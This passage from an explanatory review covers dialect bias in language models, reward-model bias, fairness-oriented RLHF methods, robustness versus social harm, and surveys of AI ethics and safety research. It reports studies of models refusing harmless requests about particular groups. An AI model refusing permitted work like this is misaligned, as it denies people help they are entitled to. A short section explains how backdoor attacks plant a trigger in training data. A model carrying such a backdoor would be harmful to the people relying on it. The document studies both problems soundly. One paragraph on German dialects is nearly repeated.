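1. Take a tweet in African American English and a version in standard English with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".
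2. Put each version into a prompt such as: A person who says this tends to be …
3. Compare the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

The dialect prompts never mention race. The researchers tested 12 models, the most recent being GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 openly about African Americans, its strongest associations included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". When they gave it only text in the dialect, its strongest associations included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant".

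Training on human ratings seems to have improved only the open associations. The table compares GPT-3, which did not have this training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. It shows how favourable each model's top adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Model | Asked about African Americans | Given only the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | −0.22 | −1.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.05 | −1.03 |

The prejudice also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. Real courts consider more evidence than this, so the results show that dialect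 can sway a model, but not how much it would matter in a real case.

HELM's fairness test and this one both change the dialect of a text but keep its meaning. HELM checks whether the model's answer stays correct, whereas Hofmann and colleagues check whether the model's judgment of the speaker stays the same. Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English but showed more prejudice against its speakers, so a model can become more robust to a dialect while becoming less fair to the people who use it.

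### Have newer models lost the prejudice?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 still find dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. They report effect sizes, which divide the average difference between the ratings of a tweet's two versions by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

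When the models rated each tweet separately, they favoured standard English on nearly every trait. The effect size was 0.59 to 0.69 for "articulate" but below 0.2 for "determined". Showing the two versions side by side made the bias worse and raised DeepSeek-V3's average effect size by 52%. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants would be using something close to the side-by-side format, so tests that rate one text at a time may understate the harm.

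Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt often increased the bias, and they present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labelled a tweet as African American English. Developers may have trained models to speak well of racial groups without doing the same for named dialects.

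An obvious remedy is to train a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score, which is robustness training applied to changes of dialect. Kondapally and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, using the scores it gave the standard English versions when rating them separately as the target. Effect sizes fell for half of the twelve traits when the model rated tweets separately. The improvement did not carry over to side-by-side ratings, where effect sizes rose for eight traits.

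The problem extends beyond African American English to German dialects. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared standard German with regional varieties such as Bavarian and found, for example, that Llama-3.1 70B consistently gave dialect speakers jobs that need less education. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) reports that every model tested, including GPT-5, rated dialect speakers less favourably.

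One study found that Llama-3.1 70B consistently gave dialect speakers jobs that need less education. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) reports that every model tested, including GPT-5, rated dialect speakers less favourably.

Comparing two varieties can't show whether a model is reacting to race or to a dialect's low prestige, so Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin (Dalhousie University, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026). They wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning and asked ten open-weight models to judge the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. Abdullah told Smith (*Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, 2026) that ordinary tests miss this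 bias because it lies in the probabilities of words and not in the final text. The result alone doesn't show harm to applicants, because a difference in probabilities harms them only if it changes a score, a ranking or a decision.

*Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a University of Washington study of interviews and tests in which everyone read the same script aloud. Chinese and Nigerian speakers got lower scores than American and British ones from both Google's and OpenAI's models.

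Models can also disadvantage users when they are not evaluating anyone. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models on 17,479 real tweets and their translations into standard English. Even after a passage in African American English, all six were more likely to continue in standard English. Depending on the model, the sentiment label changed for 15% to 53% of tweets after translation. There is no correct label for which dialect a model should write in, and the paper cites research in which Black users wanted to make that choice themselves.

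GPT-5 is the most recent model named in these studies, and many of the others are small. Newer commercial models may do better, but the results give little reason to think that size or ordinary safety training will remove the bias.

### Training on the preferences of the worst-served group

Some of the bias may come from how developers train on human ratings. Annotators choose the better of two answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

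*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on the same comparisons in standard English and in a machine translation into African American English. The models predicted the preferred answer less accurately in the translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also gave the translated answers lower scores.

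On text that people had written, six models scored standard English significantly higher, but nine scored African American English significantly higher. The models may therefore have been penalizing awkward translations as well as dialect, although the lack of a prompt with the human-written texts could also have affected the scores. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites evidence of the opposite error, in which artificial dialect makes the real effects look too small. Either way, HELM's rewritten questions are an uncertain substitute for real speech.

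A single reward model also hides disagreement between annotators. Suppose 80% of annotators like blunt answers and 20% like gentle ones, and both groups rate three possible answers on a 10-point scale.

| Answer | Majority's rating | Minority's rating | Average over annotators | Lower of the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |
| Gentle | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 3 |

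Training on the average favours the blunt answer, while training for the worse-served group favours the balanced one. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) turns the second approach into a training method with a separate reward model for each group:

max over π of [ min over k of the average of r_k(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref) ]

Here π is the language model, y is its answer to a prompt x, and r_k is group k's reward model. The last term penalises moving too far from the original model, π_ref. This is the minimax objective with rewards in place of losses. *MPO* (2025) shows that it amounts to training on a weighted average of the rewards, with the least favourable weights.

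The method assumes that one group's scores are comparable with another's, but people's choices between answers can't show whether they are. Adding 7 points to all of the minority's ratings wouldn't change its members' choices. But those ratings would then be 9, 14 and 16, so the majority would be the worse-served group for the balanced and gentle answers, and the method would pick the blunt one.

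*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) avoids this problem by training directly on the choices, without reward models. It solves

min over π of [ max over g of L_g(π) ]

where L_g measures how badly the language model predicts group g's choices. Only differences between two answers enter the loss, so adding 7 to every rating changes nothing. However, it shares the weakness of other DRO methods with noisy labels, so a group whose choices are inconsistent may take up most of the training.

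Both methods helped the groups they were designed for. *MaxMin-RLHF* reports that its answers won comparisons over 16% more often on average than answers from ordinary training, and over 33% more often for minority groups, with no loss for the majority. Group robust preference optimization lowered the worst group's loss and narrowed the differences between groups on opinion data from several countries. Both methods improved how well models matched stated preferences. In some of the *MaxMin-RLHF* experiments, those preferences were for positive or concise text, so those results provide little evidence about dialect or race.

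Applying either method to dialect would require knowing which annotators speak it, and Mire and colleagues point out that developers publish little about who their annotators are. Someone must also decide which preferences deserve protection, because the group worst served by a polite model could be one that enjoys insults about another group.

### What safety filters remove

Developers also try to stop models from producing abusive text, whatever prompt they receive. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that the methods then in use made models worse at continuing text in African American English and text that mentioned minority identities. This happened because the models learned a shortcut like the one in comment moderation, avoiding dialect and identity words as well as abuse. Training meant to make the models safer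 therefore made them less robust to a change of dialect.

Filters that discard documents scored as low-quality or toxic can have a similar effect before training starts. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research showing that these filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. The dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections, although *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* puts the number of speakers at over 30 million. Filtering contributes to this low share but can't fully explain it, since much of the web is formal writing.

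The groups that lose most can be ones a developer wouldn't expect. *DIA-HARM* (2026) tested disinformation detectors on 50 English dialects. Performance dropped most for Maltese English, Australian vernacular and the dialect of south-east England, while Ghanaian English caused few problems.

### Refusing harmless questions

A model that refuses harmful requests about a group may also refuse harmless ones about it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models for both refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. On a set of statements about different groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people. A related model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

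Refusals can also depend on who the user is. Haq and Saldías found that two open-weight models refused more often when users said they were Black. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to answer harmless questions as a person from a particular group. With a Black persona, some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time. But Llama models refused 41% of the time with a white persona, so they seem to react to any mention of race, not only to minorities.

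A model's refusals can exclude the people a study is about. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B to simulate 627 women answering a survey on the stigma of abortion. Over three runs, the model refused at least once for 75.0% of personas whose race was "Other" and 8.1% of white personas. Race may not explain the whole difference, because the model also refused more often for young, religious and less educated personas.

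With images, the pattern varies widely between models. *VISTA* (2026) asked six models about people in photographs. Qwen2-VL refused to answer for 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused for 64.7% of Asian people and 49.1% of Middle Eastern people. The other four models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group.

Al Hasan and Biswas's results suggest that uneven refusals can't be justified as necessary for safety. Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones (−0.03). The table shows four models on one benchmark.

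| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, so a developer can reduce needless refusals without causing more harmful answers. Airavata did badly on both and, despite refusing often, gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group and model in the audit.

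## Which harms remain when a system is robust?

Suppose police run face recognition on video of a lawful protest and arrest everyone it identifies. Of the first 100 people identified, 70 were at the protest and 30 only look like someone who was. Engineers then make the system robust to poor lighting and odd camera angles, and 95 of the next 100 identifications are correct. The police still arrest 100 people who have done nothing wrong. If the old system had instead missed 30 of every 100 protesters and the robust one missed only 5, the improvement would have raised the number of arrests from 70 to 95.

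A system can be robust to small changes and still be used to harm people, because the definition of this kind of robustness puts no condition on what people do with the output. Robustness preserves whatever a system does, so it helps patients if the system finds tumours but harms protesters if the system is used to find them.

### Attacks that protect people

Robustness researchers usually call anyone who tries to fool a model an attacker. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that the attacker may be a person with no other way to avoid surveillance. At the time, the company Clearview AI was collecting photographs of faces from the internet, and anyone who wanted to opt out had to send it an image of their government ID. A defence that lets a facial recognition system identify a masked bank robber also lets it identify a masked protester.

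They describe three kinds of attack that can help the people a system affects.

| Attack | What it does | Protective use |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Alters an input so that the model misreads it | A photographer publishes pictures of a protest without exposing the people in them to face recognition |
| Membership inference | Reveals whether a record was in the training data | Someone finds out whether a company used their photograph, which may help them decide whether to sue |
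| Model inversion | Recovers hidden information from a model's answers | A researcher checks whether a credit model relies on race or gender |

Hardening a system can block an audit as well as an escape. But the same defences protect people. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, resistance to membership inference keeps strangers from learning who was a patient there.

Albert and colleagues also worry about an arms race. In their scenario, protesters wear masks, and the state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing and then to glasses with patterns that confuse the software. Eventually the state stops using faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. This sequence is hypothetical, though the techniques exist, and a government might adopt such recognition methods even if nobody resisted.

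Leaving a system fragile is a poor way to protect the public, though, because a weakness that lets a well-prepared protester escape recognition may also lead the police to someone else. Raji and colleagues mention Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a false face-recognition match. They also cite a report that police in Las Vegas used unsuitable images in almost half of their face-recognition searches in one year.

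Limiting how systems are used addresses the problem more directly. Albert and colleagues recommend that companies refuse to harden systems for clients who may use them against protesters. They also recommend that companies build tools that log how clients use them and shut down when misused. They concede that it has been difficult to restrain the spyware industry with voluntary rules like these.

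### What robustness researchers wrote about their impact

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good*, used these statements to study the values of researchers who work on attacks and defences. They searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for terms such as "robust" and "attack", found 154 matches, and kept the 91 about attempts to interfere with a model.

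The four researchers first read most of the conference's 16 spotlight papers and turned the recurring assumptions into categories. All four then classified every spotlight paper, and two of them classified each of the other 75. They settled disagreements by discussion. Of the 91 papers, 88 had an impact statement.

| Content of the statement | Number out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Treats robustness as good in itself | 62 |
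| Does not treat robustness as good in itself | 11 |
| Gives too little evidence to tell | 15 |
| Mentions any negative impact | 45 |
| Mentions a security risk | 23 |
| Mentions a societal harm other than security | 13 |
| Mostly restates conclusions or future work | 58 |

The first figure depends heavily on interpretation. A researcher who doesn't mention surveillance in a short statement may still object to it. 58 of the statements mostly restate the paper, which suggests that many researchers treated the requirement as a formality. The four coders also had a stake in the answer, since they argue for using attacks against harmful systems, and they based their categories partly on papers they later classified. The figure of 13 requires less judgement, because a coder only has to check whether a statement mentions such a harm. It supports the more modest conclusion that few of these researchers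 wrote about harms outside security.

The study covers one conference in the first year of the requirement, so it can't show how attitudes have changed since. It does show that some researchers already saw the problem. For example, Yang and colleagues pointed out in their paper's statement that no technique for improving robustness can be restricted to beneficial uses.

### When a lender guards against gaming

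Robustness can also harm people who aren't trying to fool anyone. Applicants for credit often do things that raise their scores without making them more likely to repay, such as opening extra credit lines. This causes a distribution shift, because a given score no longer predicts repayment as it did in the training data. A lender can protect itself by raising the score it requires. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) studies how this affects applicants who would have repaid.

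Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. A loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and it costs $50 to appear one percentage point more likely to repay, so applicants will pay to add up to 20 points. With a threshold of 50%, people whose true chance is only 30% can get a loan. If the lender raises the threshold to 70%, only people with a true chance of at least 50% will get one.

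In a hypothetical pool of 300 applicants, 100 have a 40% chance of repaying, 100 have a 60% chance and 100 have an 80% chance. On average, 40, 60 and 80 of them will repay, or 180 in total. Those 180 people are split evenly between two groups. Group 1 has 10 people at 40%, 30 at 60% and 50 at 80%, while group 2 has 30 at each level.

Milli and colleagues measure the "social burden", which is the average amount that people who would repay a loan must spend to qualify for it, whether or not they are willing to. With a 70% threshold, someone at 60% must spend $500. Someone at 40% would have to spend $1,500, which is more than the loan is worth to them, so they give up.

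| | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to people who default | 120 | 60 |
| Rejected applicants who would have repaid, group 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Rejected applicants who would have repaid, group 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 120 | 100 |
| Social burden, group 1 | $56 | $333 |
| Social burden, group 2 | $167 | $667 |

The lender makes 20 fewer mistakes, but the burden rises for both groups and the gap between them triples, from $111 to $333. Three-quarters of the people the lender now wrongly rejects are in Group 2.

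In this example, a threshold just above 60% would reject the same people and burden everyone else much less, but only because nobody's true chance of repaying lies between 40% and 60%. If there were applicants at every level, each increase up to 70% would keep out additional people who are more likely to default than to repay. Milli and colleagues prove that any threshold that is more accurate for the lender under gaming than the original 50% also increases the social burden. If people in one group who would repay tend to have lower scores, the gap between the groups also grows, under a mild condition on costs. They suggest that lenders choose a threshold between the two extremes, depending on how much weight the lenders give to the burden.

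The gap can grow even when both groups have the same scores. Suppose they do, but group 2 has to pay $100 per point. Its burden is then twice group 1's at every threshold, so the gap grows from $56 at a threshold of 50% to $333 at 70%.

Real credit scores fit the first of these patterns. In a sample of 301,536 US scores, Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. The gap in burden grew as the threshold rose, whatever cost per point the researchers assumed. However, the data don't include what it costs people to raise their scores or how many try.

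### Unequal costs and a subsidy that backfires

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, show that unequal costs also affect who suffers from the lender's mistakes. Suppose that everyone with a true score of 50 or more will repay and nobody else will, and that people in group 1 can add up to 20 points to their scores while people in group 2 can add only 10. The correct threshold would be 70 for group 1 and 60 for group 2. If the lender must use one threshold for both and chooses 65, it accepts people in group 1 with true scores of 45 to 50, who won't repay, and rejects people in group 2 with true scores of 50 to 55, who would. At any threshold from 60 to 70, all the undeserved acceptances go to the group with lower costs and all the undeserved rejections go to the other.

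If the lender pays part of the disadvantaged group's costs of qualifying, both groups can end up worse off. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, which uses scores from 0 to 1, a lender without a subsidy sets its threshold at 0.398 and makes no mistakes about the disadvantaged group. With a subsidy of about 44%, its best threshold rises to 0.546. Under their cost formula, a disadvantaged applicant with a true score of 0.35 then has to spend 99% of what acceptance is worth, up from 47%, and some qualified people in that group are no longer accepted. Unqualified people in the advantaged group who used to be accepted no longer are, and that group pays more to qualify, so only the lender gains. A lender can avoid this outcome by keeping its decisions the same when it introduces the subsidy.

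These results assume that applicants only change how they look to the lender. If applicants instead pay off debts, and this makes them more likely to repay the loan, a higher threshold may do some good. The models also assume that lenders expect applicants to respond in the way that most benefits the applicants, but real applicants may not know how to do this.

The conflict can also be less severe than the theorems suggest. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) adds a term to the training objective that lets a developer give up some accuracy for better social outcomes. In a numerical example in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024), a decision-maker who gave more weight to accepting qualified people reduced both unfairness and manipulation, and did only slightly worse on its original objective. The example uses invented parameters, so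 it shows that these gains are possible with little loss, but not how often lenders could achieve them.

### Objections to the task itself

Some systems would be objectionable even if they imposed no unequal burden. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes this point with satire. A fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, uses an algorithm to find elderly people with few social ties, collects them with drones and turns them into food. The researchers offer to make the system fair, accountable and transparent.

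The first audit finds that the algorithm selects 44.6% of white men but no more than 3.4% of transgender or non-binary people of any race. The company collects more data, and the new selection rates for all groups lie between 41.2% and 56.9%. This is an extreme form of levelling down, since the rate for white men is still 44.6% and the system is fairer only because it kills more people in every other group. For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and relatives have 30 days to appeal. For transparency, it lists the variables the algorithm used.

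Keyes and colleagues did not include a robustness check, but adding one would not have helped either, because a system that passed would kill more reliably. The check would test whether the drones still find their intended targets at night or in a new city.

Someone who values accountability could reply that the company met only a weak form of it. Its focus groups disliked the plan from the start, and the project would have ended if the public had been able to reject it. The satire is much less effective against checks that can stop a system than against those that can only adjust it. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) extends the satire to language models trained to respect the values of different societies. Its model can choose victims according to any society's preferences, so serving more people's preferences makes the system no more acceptable.

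### The case against predictive optimization

Real systems face similar objections. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise the use of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their futures. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight important ones, including the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending. They identify seven flaws, which the table lists with an example of each and the likely effect of making the system more robust.

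| Flaw | Example | Would robustness help? |
|---|---|---|
| The training data differ from the place of use | Violent reoffending in some areas was less than a tenth as common as in a pretrial tool's training data, so courts detained too many people | Yes |
| People adapt to the score | A proposed kidney-allocation score would have discouraged patients from looking after their kidneys | Partly, but it may burden honest people |
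| Groups fare differently | COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones | Sometimes |
| The outcome is hard to predict | COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise | Rarely |
| The target is a poor stand-in for the goal | A health programme predicted patients' costs instead of their needs | No |
| A good prediction leads to a bad decision | Setting higher bail for risky defendants can make them more likely to reoffend | No |
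| People can't contest the decision | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | No |

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate unless their developers can justify them. At present, critics usually have to prove that a system is harmful.

The evidence for the seven flaws is uneven. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, Wang and colleagues have only partial evidence of all seven, which by their definition can mean evidence from a similar system or their own reasoning. They chose the eight systems for their importance and wide use, so these cases can't show that every predictive system has the same flaws. They accept that low-stakes uses, such as choosing who sees travel advertisements, need less justification.

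A defender could add that the alternative is often a human judge, who may be inconsistent and prejudiced. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these faults and allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. But they suggest alternatives besides human judgement, such as simple eligibility categories or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Whether a system is justified depends partly on how it compares with these alternatives, and a robustness test can't measure that.

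In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether COMPAS would be just if it had shown no racial disparity. Courts would still be detaining people for crimes they might commit. Narayanan thinks this question needs public debate, and complains that the focus on disparities has crowded that debate out.

### Harm from systems that do not work

Many documented harms occur for the simpler reason that the system fails at its job. The health technology company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, but an independent study in 2021 measured 0.63. According to Wang and colleagues, hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the tool before Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. Patients at those hospitals needed a model that worked in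 new places, which is what robustness research tries to provide.

Raji and colleagues argue that policymakers should ask whether a system works before weighing its benefits against its harms. One of their examples is a Google search about what to do during a seizure, which returned advice on what not to do. A model that handled negation reliably would have prevented the error without a debate about values.

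Robustness does not fix every broken system. In 2015, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had paid someone else to take their English exam. It labelled 97% of the UK tests "suspicious", and the government began cancelling visas. Raji and colleagues classify this as a design failure, because the process was designed far more to catch cheats than to protect people who were wrongly accused. Another example is a smoke alarm that users could silence by waving, but that an accidental movement could also switch off. Designing an alarm that nobody could switch off by accident would have removed the danger, which better gesture recognition would only have reduced.

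Their collection can't show whether systems that fail cause more harm than systems that work, because they started with a database of over 800 incidents and kept only those in which the technology had failed. That rule excluded most cases like the protest example.

Some systems fail because their task is impossible, and people can mistake this for a lack of robustness. Narayanan reports that journalists who tested the hiring tool Retorio got a much higher score for the same video interview when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Developers could train the tool to ignore bookshelves. But if the video contains no evidence of whether someone can do the job, the score will be stable but meaningless, and applicants will still have to perform for a machine to get work.

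### Telling the two kinds of case apart

One way to separate these cases is to imagine that the system works perfectly for everyone, everywhere, and ask who is still harmed. Robustness is a direct remedy for the failures of Epic's sepsis tool, because a perfect tool would harm none of the patients it failed. Robustness doesn't prevent the harm from the mulching algorithm, since a perfect version would still kill exactly the people its owners want to kill.

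Which harms remain depends on how the system's job is described. The health programme in the table predicted costs, and even perfect predictions would overlook sick people who had been unable to get care. The test therefore has to use the goal, meeting patients' needs, and not just the quantity in the data. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) offers questions for checking whether a prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. It also matters whose goal is used, because in the lending example, better decisions for the lender came with higher costs for borrowers who would have repaid.

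For some tasks, nobody can describe a perfect version. Raji and colleagues argue that predictive policing, for example, would need accurate records of when and where all crimes occur, which don't exist. More capable models should make fewer mistakes like the seizure answer, but they can't recover information that was never recorded.

Face recognition harmed Robert Williams by misidentifying him, but it also harms protesters when it identifies them correctly. A police force that used it only to find suspects in violent crimes would have good reason to make it more robust. If the force also scanned protests, the same improvement would let it identify more of the people there, and protecting them would require a limit on its use.

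## How do researchers and regulators relate the two agendas?

Suppose engineers improve a pneumonia detector so that it stays accurate when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. Some researchers would count this as progress on responsible AI, because they treat robustness as one part of it. Others would say the engineers had solved one case of a mathematical problem that also covers fairness. More cautious researchers see robustness as a tool that may help with fairness, and would want to measure whether this change made the detector fairer. Others see robustness and responsible AI as separate agendas that compete for money and attention, and would ask what else the engineers could have worked on.

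### Who holds each view

Heller's team at Google, Context in AI Research, treats robustness as part of responsible AI. It divides its work into data, modelling, deployment and human feedback, and addresses robustness at the modelling stage by looking for models that rely on shortcuts. At other stages, the team designs documentation for health datasets and works with grassroots groups of African researchers, and a more robust model would not remove the need for either project.

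Gupta and colleagues use worst-case games to treat robustness and fairness as cases of one formal problem. Aditi Raghunathan made a similar connection in a 2021 talk, *Lessons from robust machine learning*. On this view, both fields study how a model performs on data unlike most of its training data, such as altered inputs or members of a protected group. Raghunathan warned that more data and bigger models improve accuracy on familiar data but often fail on unfamiliar data. This account suits fairness measures based on accuracy, but it does not cover the unfairness of the hiring model that predicts prejudiced managers' ratings perfectly for every group.

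Raghunathan spoke at a NeurIPS workshop whose organisers mostly described robustness as a tool for fairness. In their statement, *Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Causality and Robustness*, Schrouff, Dieng and colleagues wrote that robustness research had produced promising ways to improve fairness. They also listed open questions, including whether fairness guarantees hold under distribution shift and how attackers might target fairness. The programme had some discouraging entries, such as a talk on the impossibility of learning fairly from corrupted data.

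These views are compatible, and some of the same people contributed to more than one of them. Heller thanks two of the workshop's organisers, Jessica Schrouff and Awa Dieng, for their contributions to the Google team's work. A third organiser, Golnoosh Farnadi, gave a tutorial the next year on how fairness intersects with privacy, robustness and explainability. In it, Farnadi, Liao and Creager (2022, *Algorithmic Fairness*) reminded their audience that fair machine learning is not the only way to reduce harm from AI.

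The idea of competing agendas comes from a different dispute, between AI ethics and AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a "distraction argument" against AI safety, which is that worry about unlikely future catastrophes takes talent and money away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. A complaint from the other side is that ethics researchers make recommendations too vague for engineers to carry out. The distraction argument is directed at research on catastrophic risk, so someone who accepts it can still welcome a more reliable pneumonia detector.

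### One-way help and mutual reduction

Liu and colleagues, whose survey matched invariance methods with fairness measures, try to make such connections precise by comparing definitions of distribution shift with definitions of problems in AI safety. They use "AI safety" broadly to cover fairness, security, trustworthiness and wider access to AI research.

Some of the survey's links between the two agendas run one way, meaning that a method for handling a kind of shift also helps with a safety goal. The fairness links are of this type. For example, group DRO can bring groups' losses closer together, although it does not limit the gap between them. Other links are mutual reductions, in which the two problems have matching definitions, so researchers can restate either problem as the other and exchange methods.

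Shortcuts and backdoor attacks are one pair of problems that can each be reduced to the other. In a backdoor attack, an attacker might add a small mark to some training images and ensure that they are all labelled "healthy". The trained model works normally on ordinary images but outputs "healthy" whenever the mark is present. The mark is a shortcut because it predicts the label in the poisoned data but is irrelevant elsewhere. Liu and colleagues suggest that defences against backdoors could therefore help remove shortcuts, and vice versa.

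Even when the definitions match, a particular method may not transfer. Some defences find and discard suspicious images, which does little harm if the attacker altered only a few. But in the earlier COVID-19 example, every image of the disease carries the X-ray machine's signature, so discarding images with that signature would leave the model no cases to learn from.

The fairness links also need care when a developer combines them. Some methods in the survey impose two conditions on Φ, the part of a model that summarizes each input:

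- The summaries have the same distribution in every environment, which gives demographic parity.
- Each summary implies the same chance of disease in every environment, which gives sufficiency.

Liu and colleagues suggest adapting methods like these to race, gender and age. To test the idea, let the environments be women and men. In either group,

share who are sick = sum over all summaries φ of P(φ) × P(sick given φ)

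If both factors on the right are the same for women and men, the share on the left must be the same too, so the conditions can hold together only if the disease is equally common in both groups. In the training population of the earlier X-ray example, 79.4% of women and 4.5% of men were sick, so no model can satisfy both conditions, not even one that ignores the X-ray. If a developer forces the summaries to have the same distribution for women and men, a given summary must correspond, on average, to a risk 75 percentage points higher for a woman than for a man.

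Other methods in the survey combine the first condition with equalized odds. The formula from the income experiment shows that if two groups have the same true-positive and false-positive rates but different shares of sick people, their rates of positive predictions can match only when the true-positive rate equals the false-positive rate. The model then flags sick and healthy people equally often. So even if each link in the survey is sound, a combination of them can still rule out every useful model. In practice, developers usually impose such conditions as penalties, which allow a compromise.

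### How often the fields engage with each other

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) measured how much AI ethics and AI safety researchers discuss each other's concerns. For ethics, they used all 1,775 papers from the two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection, for a total of 1,780 papers.

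A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score reflects how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. The integration score reflects how far the paper combines the two fields' ideas in one framework. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
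| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Disengaged papers made up 95.4% of the 3,536 papers with available full text. This category includes any narrow technical paper that had no reason to mention the other field, so the label does not necessarily mean a refusal to engage.

One of the two researchers also read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it up to three detailed topics. Robustness and adversarial resilience was a topic of 20.19% of the disengaged papers but none of the 59 bridging papers. At the disengaged papers' rate, about 12 of the 59 would have had this topic, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The result fits the earlier finding that few adversarial-robustness researchers wrote about harms outside security.

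The zero is good evidence that researchers who write about the divide rarely work on robustness, but much weaker evidence about the technical work described in earlier sections. A paper can connect robustness with fairness by using group DRO to protect a minority, but if it doesn't discuss another field's positions, it would score too low on engagement to count as bridging. In papers about the relation between the fields, values and governance may also have filled the three topics recorded for each paper.

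Safety and ethics researchers both study distribution shift, but safety researchers mostly ask how much performance a model loses, while ethics researchers ask what happens to fairness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two fields study how their safeguards interact and who is harmed when those safeguards conflict. One of their examples is the finding that methods for reducing toxic text can bias a model against marginalised groups.

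To check the language model's scores, the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed some of their own scores, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62 but means that these higher figures are not independent of the model.

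They checked only 100 disengaged papers. If 1% of all disengaged papers belonged in another mode, that would be 34 papers, more than half the size of the bridging group. An error of this size would hardly change the 95.4% figure, but it could change conclusions about the 59 bridging papers.

### Who writes papers together

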